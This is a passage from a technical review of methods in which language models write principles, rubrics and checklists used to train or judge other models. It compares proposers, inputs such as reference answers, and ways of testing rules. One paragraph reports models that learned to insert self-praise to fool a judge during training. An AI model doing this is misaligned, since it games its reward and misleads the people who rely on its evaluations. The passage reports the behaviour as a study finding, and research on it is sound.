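Training directly on the reference answers didn't improve these models, and asking them to revise without a principle helped very little. The large gains came from training on revisions that the models had written themselves. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of STaPLe's improvement remained when the researchers left the principles out of the training text, and including them added 1.6 to 2.8 points. The principles may have contributed more than that, because the model had used them to write the revisions even when they were left out of the training text. Testing a version that wrote its revisions without any principles would have separated the effect of the principles from the effect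 of training on self-written revisions.

In the fourth round, only Qwen kept improving. Llama fell from 35.6 to 33.4 and Granite from 39.8 to 38.4.

The discovery step produces thousands of principles, too many for anyone to review. The researchers convert each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, group principles whose numbers are close, and replace every principle in a group with the group's most central one. This left constitutions of 29 to 49 principles, and training on the reduced set worked about as well as training on all of them (last column of the table).

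Those constitutions are easy to read, but many of their principles are poor. Many entries are only names, such as "Clarity and Conciseness", and Qwen's list has more than a dozen variations on clarity. Some are too narrow to be principles, such as Granite's "Recipe Variety" and Qwen's "Clarify Distinctiveness of Breeds". One of Llama's recommends "a plausible yet incomplete answer or an educated guess" when direct information is missing, which is nearly the opposite of the rule our loan model needs. It may have come from the trivia questions in the training data, where a guess is more likely to share words with the reference answer than an admission of ignorance is.

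A model can therefore propose useful principles for itself, at least when someone supplies good answers to compare with. Comparison with these reference answers reveals that something is wrong, which a stronger proposer would otherwise have to point out. Because STaPLe measures success by resemblance to the reference, the principles will reproduce whatever patterns the reference answers have.

### A stronger proposer

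*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) contains the most systematic comparison of strong and weak advisers. It covers thirteen open-weight models, with between 1 billion and 120 billion parameters, and pairs each one as a teacher with every model as a student, including itself, giving 169 pairs. The teachers wrote critiques, which the students used while answering but were not trained on.

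Each student attempted a problem, and a program checked the answer. If the answer was wrong, the teacher read the attempt and wrote feedback without revealing the solution, and the student tried again, up to ten attempts in all. The problems came from Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), Codeforces (competitive programming), Linguini (puzzles about unfamiliar languages) and ARC-AGI1 (puzzles about inferring how one coloured grid becomes another).

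A student with ten attempts will solve more problems than a student with one, whatever the feedback is worth. So the researchers also had students retry with only an instruction to revise. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved within ten attempts:

| Task | Unguided retries | Feedback from itself | Feedback from its best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
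| Codeforces | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Linguini | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| ARC-AGI1 | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

Cupiał and colleagues report that the best teacher added 9.2 to 16.6 points over unguided retries (the lower figure is 9.6 in their table). Self-feedback was much less reliable. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, solved 67.8 per cent of the Omni-MATH problems with unguided retries but only 61.5 per cent with its own feedback.

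These gains somewhat overstate how much the teachers help. The researchers picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results, and the highest of thirteen noisy scores is usually a little too high. The student was also one of the thirteen candidates, so the "best teacher" could never do worse than self-feedback. A developer who has to pick a teacher in advance should expect smaller gains.

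More surprisingly, the choice of teacher mattered little across the whole grid. It accounted for 1.3 to 12.4 per cent of the variation in gains, depending on the task, while the choice of student accounted for 77.1 to 96.5 per cent.

The teacher still matters when the student is very weak. With its best teacher, the 1-billion-parameter Llama gained 24 points on Omni-MATH and 20 on Codeforces over its first attempt, compared with 7 and 1 from unguided retries. But it gained less than 2 points on each of the two puzzle tasks, even with its best teacher.

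The percentages also depend on which students were in the grid. The students ranged from that Llama, which solved almost nothing on its first attempts, to models that solved most of the programming problems. If they had been more similar, the teachers would have accounted for a larger share of the variation. A developer usually has one target model and needs to choose a teacher for it. For a given student, the gap between its best and worst teachers averaged 9 to 16 points, about as large as the gain from having a good teacher at all.

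All four tasks also have answers that a program can check. When a teacher tells a student that its grid has the wrong rotation, both can find out at once whether the advice worked. The results may not carry over to rules about questions no program could settle, such as whether a model should help with a tobacco company's business plan.

### Why a good solver can be a poor teacher

Models that are better at solving problems tend to be better teachers, but only loosely, so a developer can't rely on a leaderboard alone to choose a proposer. Cupiał and colleagues ranked models by how many problems each solved on its first attempt, then compared that ranking with how well they taught. In 28.9 to 41.4 per cent of comparisons between two teachers of the same student, the teacher that was worse at the task got the better result. The figure would have been about 50 per cent if solving skill were unrelated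 to teaching skill.

Size did not reliably predict the best teacher either. The best programming teacher for the 8-billion-parameter Llama was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that was far better at programming than the Llama. The best mathematics teacher for Gemma4-31B was Qwen3.5-9B, although Gemma's own feedback was only 1.4 points behind.

Solving a problem takes one correct route to the answer, but a teacher has to work out which route the student took, find where it went wrong, and write something that this student can act on. In one ARC puzzle, Gemma4-31B had to arrange four copies of a coloured shape in a cross. It placed them in a cross correctly but flipped some copies that it should have rotated. Its teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote that the cross was right but the transformations were wrong, and gave the correct rotation for each arm. Gemma solved the puzzle on its next attempt. If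 the teacher had just solved the puzzle again and described its own method, Gemma might still have had to work out which of its own steps to change.

Knowing the answer does help a teacher that would otherwise struggle to find it. In a smaller experiment with only the Gemma models, giving the teacher the correct answer raised the share of Linguini puzzles solved from 19.5 to 46.3 per cent. It made much less difference on Omni-MATH, where diagnosis or the students themselves apparently limited the teachers more than not knowing the answer did.

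*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the student's side of the problem. It measured how well one model could convey to another each of 1,270 criteria for judging texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One model labelled texts according to the criterion. The other saw the labels and wrote a prompt to reproduce them, and the researchers checked whether that prompt gave the same labels on new texts. The study covered every pairing of 14 models with between 1.2 billion and 73 billion parameters.

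Models with up to about 3 billion parameters did no better than chance even on mechanical rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark. At 7 billion, an explanation of how the criterion works was the best kind of message for 47 per cent of the concepts. At 70 billion, a message combining a name, a definition, an explanation and examples was best for 66 per cent. These models are a generation or more old, so the exact sizes at which these changes occur will have shifted. But long, detailed rules written by a strong proposer may suit models like the proposer better than the weaker model being trained.

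Spangher and colleagues also found that a name may be enough for one family of models but need a definition for another. This could explain why STaPLe's labels worked without definitions, since Llama both wrote labels such as "Directness and Assertiveness" and had to interpret them. A different target model might need the label defined. For the same reason, a proposer from the target's own family may have a small advantage.

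### Can the target surpass its proposer?

The proposer's ability need not limit the target's, because a rule describes a good answer without supplying one. An editor can tell a novelist that a chapter drags without being able to write the novel. The limit does roughly hold for plain copying, since a model trained to reproduce another model's typical answers has little reason to do better than those answers. One argument for always using the strongest available proposer, that a student can't learn what its teacher doesn't know, therefore applies better to copying than to rules.

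SAMI is one counterexample, since mixtral-8x7b beat the model that had written its rules. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models for open-ended writing, is a clearer one. Qwen3-32B wrote a rubric for each of 19,000 writing requests. For most requests, it also wrote five answers and chose the best by its own rubric as a training example. It later scored the small models' answers during reinforcement learning. On WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 writing requests, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.681 to 0.863 and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 0.713 to 0.871, both above Qwen3-32B's 0.788.

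The comparison favors the small models because they had a rubric in their prompts during the test, while Qwen3-32B answered without one. Another 4-billion-parameter model, which had learned from Qwen3-32B's rubrics, wrote the rubrics for the small models. Rubrics help even without training the model that writes the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model, scored 0.796 alone and 0.864 after revising its answers with rubrics from the same small rubric writer. If Qwen3-32B gained as much from them, it would reach about 0.856, and most of the small models' lead would disappear. The small models would still have caught up with a model at least four times their size that had supplied all their training.

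That DeepSeek result is another success for a weaker proposer. The same model scored 0.838 with rubrics written by people and 0.849 with rubrics from Kimi-K2, one of the strongest writers in the comparison. The small rubric writer's rubrics produced a higher score than either, though it had learned from 19,000 rubrics written by a larger model.

Zhao and colleagues found that the student model's score depended heavily on how Qwen3-32B wrote the rubrics. In their main method, Qwen3-32B lists 15 to 20 possible criteria, merges them into 5 to 8, and then describes each score range. They compared this with asking for the whole rubric in a single call. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 0.863 with the staged rubrics and 0.766 with the single-call ones, which is below Qwen3-32B's own 0.788. When trained on Qwen3-32B's answers without rubrics, the student scored 0.725. The rubric-writing procedure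 therefore determined whether the student outscored its proposer, and a developer may gain more by improving that procedure than by paying for a larger model.

The target could outperform the proposer for two reasons. It learned from the best of five answers, which is a higher standard than the proposer's average. In reinforcement learning, it could also produce answers that Qwen3-32B would never have written, and Qwen3-32B only had to identify them as good.

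The ceiling argument does hold for faults that the proposer shares with the target, such as treating 5 per cent as a reasonable default interest rate. The target may learn to write better or calculate more accurately than the proposer and still guess the rate, because nothing in its training discouraged guessing.

### Criteria for choosing

How strong the proposer must be depends mostly on how much people have already done. If they have decided what the rules should cover and only need the wording, a small model will probably be enough, as it was in SAMI. If they have good reference answers, the target may be able to find its own principles, though someone should read these before training to check for any like Llama's educated guess. A stronger proposer is most useful when nobody knows what is wrong with the target's answers and no references exist, because it then has to find the fault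 unaided.

The developer can test that ability directly by having someone note the faults in thirty or forty of the target's answers, then giving the same answers to each candidate proposer without the notes. A candidate that complains about the tone of the loan answers but misses the guessed rate is a poor choice, even if it does well on mathematics benchmarks. The target itself and a cheap model are worth including among the candidates, since either may be good enough.

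The rules also have to work for the target. Before any training, the developer can put each candidate's rules in the target's prompt and see how its answers change, using plain retries for comparison. The chosen proposer should be measured on different questions from those used to choose it, or the result will have the same bias as the best-teacher scores. If the target can't follow even simple rules from any candidate, a better proposer is unlikely to help, and the money would be better spent on a more capable target.

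## Choosing what the proposer sees

A proposer can use only its training and what the developer shows it. If it sees only the question about the $200,000 loan, it might write that the answer should state a monthly payment clearly, and the reply of $1,169 would meet that rule. If it also sees that reply, it may notice that the reply assumes a rate of 5 per cent, which the user never mentioned. If it then sees a second reply that asks for the rate, and is told that people preferred it, the missing rate is hard to overlook.

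Developers mostly choose among five inputs:

| Input | What it reveals | What it hides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | What the user explicitly asked for | The target's actual mistakes | Almost nothing |
| Failed answers | Mistakes the target really makes | What a good answer would contain | Generating answers and finding the bad ones |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Differences that go with approval | The reason for each choice | A judgment on every pair |
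| A reference answer | Facts the proposer may not know | Other good answers | An expert or strong model to write it |
| Expert rubrics for similar prompts | How specialists write and weigh criteria | Whatever is peculiar to the new prompt | A collection of expert rubrics |

### What a reference answer is worth

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how much it helps to show the proposer a reference answer. They wanted to use reinforcement learning on medical and scientific questions whose answers a program can't check. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. The models wrote 7.5 on average. Each criterion was labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

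The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored them, and training favoured the answers that scored above the average for their prompt. GPT-4o-mini either checked each criterion separately, with the results combined in a weighted sum, or read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked slightly better overall. With about 20,000 training questions in each subject, training on it beat training on marks given without a rubric by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physicians' rubrics, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

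To compare sources of rubrics, the researchers held out 1,000 HealthBench conversations and trained on about 3,500 others. The table gives scores on the held-out conversations:

| What the target learned from | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's mark, no rubric or reference | 23.9 |
| Judge's mark, comparing with the reference | 31.7 |
| Model's rubric, written without a reference | 32.0 |
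| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Model's rubric, written from a reference | 35.9 |

Showing the proposer an expert reference answer added 3.9 points. Fine-tuning the target model on expert answers gave the worst result in the table, so these answers were far more useful as a source of criteria than as training examples. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat grading against the reference, but the two methods scored 32.0 and 31.7, which is no real difference on 1,000 conversations.

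The model's rubrics also finished 1.1 points ahead of the physicians', but that gap is too small to show that they are better, since what appears to be nearly the same training set-up scored 37.2 instead of 35.9 in another experiment. Still, one might have expected the physicians' rubrics to do best, because HealthBench scores answers with rubrics of that kind.

The researchers then hid the references and varied the proposer. Rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2, those from GPT-4o-mini and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen to 32.7 each, and those from o3-mini to 32.4. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen, no larger than the target, led to 31.9, slightly above the 31.1 from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Giving o3-mini a reference raised the score by 3.5 points, while replacing o3-mini with GPT-4o, without a reference, raised it by 1.8. A developer might therefore do better to pay for good reference answers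 than for a better proposer. Current models have more medical knowledge than these did, so the gap may have narrowed.

A generic rubric with four criteria (correct, complete, concise and helpful) did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the generic rubric's failure to cover each prompt's requirements or likely mistakes.

Specific rubrics also helped small judges. The researchers took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved and had OpenAI's o3 make a worse version of each. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest gained most. Rubrics written without references helped less. In training, rubrics raised the target's score from 22.0 to 26.7 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 24.9 to 25.0 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

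### What a reference answer hides

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric makes "about 150" an essential criterion. A proposer given only the question might have required the formula's dose and left out the caution. But the criterion fails an answer that recommends a different starting dose for good reasons, and if the reference is wrong, training teaches the weaker model the wrong dose.

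*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes this as a problem wherever many answers are acceptable. Rubrics drawn from one reference tend to be either too generic or so specific that they penalise equally good alternatives. The paper studies software that generates pictures of people wearing clothes they haven't tried on, a task with a much wider range of good outputs than dosing.

A reference can also contribute less to the criteria than it seems to. One question asked whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the reference was one sentence giving the answer, ethanol. Only one of the proposer's seven criteria restated that sentence. The others came from the question and the proposer's own knowledge. The question also asked about "immulcifiers", probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and one important criterion required the answer to explain how immulcifiers affect solubility.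 A target that pointed out the mistake could lose points for doing so.

Collecting references for every new prompt is expensive. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) proposes using them only while training a rubric writer. A teacher model is given the question and the reference, while a student model is given only the question. As the student writes, training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. The student can learn what sort of criteria a reference leads to, but it still can't put a specific fact, such as the right dose, in a new rubric unless it has learned that fact.

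### Showing the proposer the target's mistakes

The proposers in *Rubrics as Rewards* never saw the target's answers, which seems to have made their pitfall criteria less useful. Removing all of these criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing a useful pitfall requires anticipating how the model will fail, which is hard to do from a question and a perfect answer. ITERALIGN gave GPT-4 the target's red-team failures, so it did not have to guess them.

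*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write checklists. In one, the model saw only the user's instruction and extracted a checklist from it. In the other, it also read answers from four smaller Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and listed the ways an answer could fail. Nobody marked the answers as good or bad; the researchers relied on the models' different sizes to produce a range of quality.

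They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences derived from each set of checklists. All three benchmarks in the table test whether a model follows detailed instructions:

| Checklists written from | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| The prompt alone | 76.9 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| The prompt and answers | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

Including the answers made a modest difference on two benchmarks and none on InFoBench, where the prompt alone produced the whole gain. That makes sense for instructions that already spell out what the user wants. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that a checklist written from the prompt may only repeat it, and a target model that already follows instructions fairly well has little to learn from that. When they compared 50 pairs of checklists by hand, they preferred the version based on answers 28 times and the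 prompt-only version 19 times. Small models generated the answers, so the additional input took little compute.

A target's mistakes also change during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites models that learned to praise their own answers, adding lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant" that fooled the judge. People writing a rubric before training are unlikely to include a rule against this. The paper's system uses o3-mini to compare the target's current answers with those from an earlier version of it, or from the model before training, and turn the differences into new criteria. It compares eight pairs of answers per prompt and adds about eight criteria. This improved results by up to 8 per cent over keeping the original human-written rubrics.

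They found that models identify new criteria more easily from two answers than from one. But the instructions forbid o3-mini to add anything that isn't based on one of the answers, so it can miss a fault that both share. For example, if the old and new versions of the target model both assume 5 per cent, comparing their answers won't reveal that the figure is a guess.

### Principles from preference pairs

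When people have already said which answer they prefer, the proposer can try to work out why. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this as compression: they look for a short list of principles from which a model can reconstruct the original choices. Formally, they want the constitution

c* = arg max agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

where p₀ is the set of original preferences and p_M(c) is the set that model M produces when it judges the same pairs by constitution c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match.

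The algorithm builds a constitution from proposed principles instead of searching every possible constitution. A model reads one pair of answers at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice between them, such as "select the more polite output". The system groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for the first answer, the second, or neither if the principle is irrelevant. The system discards principles that are relevant to less than 10 per cent of the pairs or that don't help, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top n. Skipping the testing and filtering hurt the results more than any other change the researchers tried.

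A model agrees with most ordinary human preferences without any constitution, so they are a poor test of this method. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed the choices in a set of human preferences. From 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o wrote principles that let it match 66 per cent of the choices in 65 new pairs, compared with 27 per cent when it was asked only to pick the better answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so a weak judge may be unable to apply rules that conflict with its default choices.

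A principle can predict people's choices without being the reason for them. Suppose people compare 20 pairs of loan answers and always prefer the one that asks for the interest rate. A question is shorter than a calculation, so the preferred answer is also the shorter one in 19 pairs. "Select the shorter answer" therefore reconstructs 95 per cent of the choices, although nobody cared about length. A target trained on that principle might learn to reply "$1,169" without showing any working. Only pairs for which the two explanations predict different choices, such as a long answer that asks for the rate beside a short one that guesses, can show which explanation is right.

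Similar principles also match real preference data. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to nearly all the choices in PRISM, a collection of ratings from people in many countries, and matched 57.7 per cent of those it applied to. A preference for numbered lists was relevant to only 12 per cent of pairs in the AlpacaEval data, but matched 73.4 per cent of those. The raters may have wanted more information or clearer structure rather than length or lists for their own sake. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show causation and that several different constitutions may fit the same choices equally well. They recommend using such principles to look for biases in the data, which is safer than training a model on the principles without reading them first.

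*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses preference pairs to write a rubric for each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini sees the prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and writes two kinds of criteria. Hard rules are requirements stated in the prompt, such as "fewer than two paragraphs". Principles are general qualities that distinguish the preferred answer. To find them, the model lists concrete differences between the answers, then has to rewrite each one without names, facts or topics. For the loan pair, "asks for the interest rate" would have to become something like "identifies missing information before calculating". The same instruction would rule out the criterion about 150 milliequivalents, so the developer's instructions can remove detail that the evidence supplied.

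A model then judges the pair using the finished rubric, and the system discards the rubric if the model prefers the wrong answer. This removes rubrics that contradict the preferences, but in the loan case it would keep a rubric that rewards brevity.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen-3-8B to write such rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them. The pair averaged 70.1 per cent on ten tests of choosing the better answer, compared with 57.7 for the original Qwen-3-8B doing both jobs. The researchers credit contrastive writing and filtering, but they also trained the judge, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rubrics. GPT-4.1-mini's rubrics with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as judge averaged 71.3 without this training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the fine-tuned pair's preferences improved from 21.6 to 23.8 on HealthBench, about a point more than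 with two other reward models.

Existing preference data are easy to reuse, but the "preferred" answer wasn't always chosen by a person. For its medical and science questions, *OpenRubrics* used reward models to rank answers from several open models. Rubrics written from the resulting pairs explain the reward models' rankings, which may or may not match what experts would prefer.

### Borrowing experts' rubrics

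Physicians have already written thousands of rubrics for HealthBench, and a proposer can use them as examples. For each new query, *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) finds 20 similar queries and shows their rubrics to Qwen3-14B before it writes its own. The paper scores the same answers with the generated rubrics and the physicians' rubrics, then measures how well the two rankings agree, using a Spearman correlation (1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was 0.43 with the prompt alone, 0.47 with 20 random examples and 0.50 with 20 similar ones. Also turning off the model's reasoning raised it to 0.55, so only part of the improvement came from finding relevant examples.

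Retrieval helped the generated rubrics cover more of the physicians' criteria, cutting the share they missed from 56 to 41 per cent, as measured by text similarity. It also made the rubrics more repetitive. A rubric might reward urging a transfer to hospital and separately penalise failing to urge it, which counts the same point twice.

Dhole and Agichtein print both versions for a woman who writes that she is in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. These are some of the criteria, shortened:

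| From the prompt alone | With physicians' rubrics for similar queries |
|---|---|
| +5: recommends immediate transfer if complications arise | +10: advises calling for emergency help immediately |
| +4: lists red flags that require transfer | +9: identifies danger signs, including maternal shock |
| +3: explains how to arrange transport | +8: explains how to manage complications while awaiting transfer |
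| −4: does not downplay the urgency | −10: recommends delaying transfer or downplays the urgency |

The prompt-only criterion in the last row has a serious mistake. It takes 4 points away from an answer for *not* downplaying the urgency, but a criterion with negative points should describe bad behaviour. All five negative criteria in the prompt-only version have this fault. They add up to −17 and the positive criteria to +17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero. In the version with retrieved examples, one of the five negative criteria has the fault, and a perfect answer would get 47 of the 57 points.

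The same thing probably happened with other queries. Over 300 queries, human-written answers averaged −0.035 under the prompt-only rubrics, 0.397 under rubrics written with random examples, and 0.366 under the physicians' own. So examples may help mostly by showing the proposer how to write a negative criterion, which a developer could also explain in a sentence of the prompt.

Both versions omit some of what the physicians considered important. The physicians rewarded specific advice for a prolapsed umbilical cord and penalised recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself. The version with examples instead rewards advice on monitoring the baby's vital signs, which is a job for the staff. But the physicians' rubric also contradicts itself, giving 7 points for suggesting light pressure in a prolonged labour and deducting 10 for suggesting light abdominal pressure.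 If a system retrieved that rubric as an example, the proposer could learn from the physicians' expertise but also copy the contradiction.

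## Testing, editing and removing proposed rules

Untested rules can make a model judge answers less accurately than it would with no rules. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o choose the better answer in 350 difficult pairs. It was right 55.6 per cent of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9 per cent with rubrics it had written from the prompts alone. When it also saw sample answers while writing the rubrics, its accuracy rose to 66.8 per cent. Llama-3.1-405B, however, scored 57.4 per cent without a rubric and 56.0 per cent with rubrics it had written with the help of sample answers.

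It therefore makes sense to treat each proposed rule as a hypothesis that the target model will answer better with the rule in its prompt than without it. To test the loan rule, a developer could run the target model on 40 questions that leave out the interest rate and 40 that state it. If the rule works, adding it will make the model guess less often on the first 40 without making it ask needless questions on the second 40.

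### Keeping a rule only if the score rises

Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC*, automated this kind of test for a narrow task, marking private information in documents. People had already labelled the private phrases, so a program could count the errors and the system needed no judge. The rules stay in the target model's prompt, with no training. In the basic version one model does every job, so it is both proposer and target. The loop has five steps:

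1. The model marks private phrases in a batch of eight documents, following the current rules. At the start there are none, and it uses its own judgment.
2. A program compares the marks with the labels and lists the misses and false alarms, with some of the surrounding text.
3. The model reads a sample of these errors and the current rules, and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule.
4. If the decision is to add or edit, the model writes the new wording. It has to state what to mark and what to leave alone, and it may not copy private text from the examples.
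5. The model marks the same eight documents again under the changed rules. If the score rises, the change stays. If not, the system tries again a fixed number of times and then goes back to the old rules.

Every five batches, the system also scores the current rules on 16 validation documents, and at the end it keeps the version that scored highest. Another 16 documents serve as the final test.

The score is F1, which combines correct marks (TP), false alarms (FP) and misses (FN):

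F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The table gives F1 on the test documents, multiplied by 100. GEPA and MIPRO are earlier methods in which a model rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score well, without dividing the prompt into separate rules. All models are from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Documents | Model size | MAC | GEPA | MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 3B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| Legal | 7B | 55.1 | 52.1 | 38.6 |
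| Legal | 14B | 67.3 | 50.1 | 44.3 |
| Finance | 3B | 30.1 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| Finance | 7B | 37.5 | 22.5 | 22.3 |
| Finance | 14B | 45.5 | 28.8 | 26.8 |
| Healthcare | 3B | 9.7 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| Healthcare | 7B | 20.1 | 12.9 | 16.8 |
| Healthcare | 14B | 26.7 | 16.8 | 20.6 |

MAC won in eight of the nine settings. It lost on healthcare documents at 3B, where Thareja and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to diagnose errors across 49 kinds of private information. A more specific reason may be that the model kept the everyday meaning of "private" although the labels contradicted it. More than half of the text in these documents counts as private, apparently including diagnoses and treatments. The 14B model's rules cover both, but the 3B model's first three rules list names, dates and phone numbers, and exclude ordinary clinical terms.

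But 16 test documents are very few. A later experiment in the paper appears to repeat the same setting, and there MAC's healthcare score at 3B is 16 to 17, level with GEPA. At 14B it is 16 instead of the 26.7 reported earlier. The healthcare results could therefore favor either method, and MAC's 3-point lead on legal documents at 7B is weak evidence. Its large leads on legal and finance documents at 3B are more convincing. MAC also used more computation than its rivals. Thareja and colleagues allowed each method 480 passes, but MAC's 20 batches of eight documents, each used three times, take up all 480 before any retests.

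Retesting on the same batch can also make a useless rule look helpful, because the model samples its answers at random and its score would vary even if the rules stayed the same. Suppose none of the proposed rules has any effect and the system makes up to three attempts. The old score and the three new ones then come from the same distribution, so the old score is the highest only a quarter of the time, and the system would accept a useless rule in the other three-quarters of cases. Checking on the validation documents limits the damage but doesn't remove the rule. A developer can guard against this by running the old and new rules several times each, on documents that didn't prompt the change, and requiring more than a tiny improvement.

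### When a higher score means a worse rule

Suppose a batch contains eight private phrases, and the target marks them under the old rules and then with a new one:

| | Correct tags | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12/18 = 0.67 |
| With the new rule | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10/14 = 0.71 |

The new rule removed three false alarms but made the model miss one more private phrase. F1 rises, so MAC would keep the rule. But the rule is an improvement only if a miss is less than three times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is probably far worse than that if the phrase is a patient's name in a document that a hospital is about to publish.

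A different score would reject the rule. F2 gives misses four times the weight of false alarms:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

It falls from 30/42 = 0.71 to 25/38 = 0.66. The developer could also keep F1 and reject any change that increases the number of misses.

MAC's prompts describe misses as worse than false alarms and instruct the model to mark a phrase when in doubt. But the acceptance test gives the two errors equal weight, so the instruction to avoid misses has little force. On legal documents, the 3B model ended up finding only 25 per cent of the private phrases, while 64 per cent of the phrases it marked were correct.

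A developer could easily make the same mistake with the loan rule by counting only how often the model guesses an interest rate. The best-scoring rule may then be one that makes the model ask a question before every answer. It is safer to choose the score, and any limits on side effects, before seeing which rules would pass.

### Teaching a small model to write rules

The 3B models in MAC wrote short, repetitive rules and tended to add a new rule when they should have edited or removed an old one. MAC+ is meant to correct this by distillation. Thareja and colleagues ran MAC with the 14B model on healthcare and finance documents and recorded what it read and wrote in each role. They then fine-tuned 3B models on these inputs and outputs, using 1,000 examples of writing a new rule, 697 of choosing what to change and 132 of editing. They tested the fine-tuned models on legal documents, so the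 models couldn't succeed by repeating rules memorised from medical records.

F1 on legal documents rose from 36.0 to 59.0, slightly above the 56.6 a 3B model reached after ordinary fine-tuning on labelled legal documents. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, chose the trained rule-writer's new rules over the untrained one's in 97 per cent of comparisons.

This result doesn't show how much training the rule-writers helped, because the researchers also fine-tuned the model that tags the documents, using another 1,000 of the 14B model's records. They report that the tagger's F1 rose from 32.9 to 59.02, which is also the score of the whole system. Much of the gain may therefore come from better tagging rather than better rules. Testing the trained rule-writers with a tagger that hadn't been fine-tuned would have separated the two effects. The judge's preference can't separate them, because the judge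 compared the wording of the rules without checking whether they reduced errors.

### How specific should a rule be?

Kundu and colleagues made the earliest careful comparison of specific and general principles in 2023. They trained two preference models on the same questions and pairs of answers, labelling the pairs for one model with principles against particular traits and for the other with nine versions of "do what is best for humanity". The general principles worked nearly as well on some traits. They did worst on AI systems insisting on an identity of their own, where the model trained with them preferred the harmless answer only about 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because that trait's connection with humanity's good is less obvious.

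The general principles worked only in the largest model (175 billion parameters), not in the next largest (52 billion). Much smaller models are more capable now, so the threshold has probably moved, but a weak target model probably still needs more detailed rules than a strong one. Kundu and colleagues also warn that a model's idea of what is good for humanity depends on its training data and will vary with culture, language and period. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the tradeoff in legal terms: a more general principle covers more cases, but it is harder to predict how it will be applied.

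*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence for specific rules, from a simulated game. Six language-model agents on a small grid gathered materials for their team's building project, and every ten turns the game eliminated the agent that had contributed least. The researchers scored each constitution on productivity, survival and lack of conflict, out of a maximum of 0.6.

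Agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249 and spent 62 per cent of their actions communicating. Agents given five rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt scored 0.332. Agents given rules from a search that repeatedly tested and revised them scored 0.556. The first of those rules was to deposit needed materials immediately, which an agent carrying wood can do without working out what "helpful" means.

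The comparison with Claude is somewhat unfair. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print doesn't mention the score and describes a game with no explicit winner. The search optimised that score for up to 30 rounds in the same game they used for the final test. The result is good evidence for testing rules repeatedly, but weaker evidence that concrete rules are better in general, since a rule like "Deposit first" would be useless in a game without deposits.

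For the loan model, "be helpful" is too vague and "ask for the mortgage rate" is too narrow. The principle of asking for any missing figure covers more cases than the second and still tells the model what to do. The developer can check its scope by testing it on loans, on other kinds of calculation, and on questions where the user only wants a rough estimate. If the model asks for missing figures when the user only wants an estimate, the principle needs an exception.

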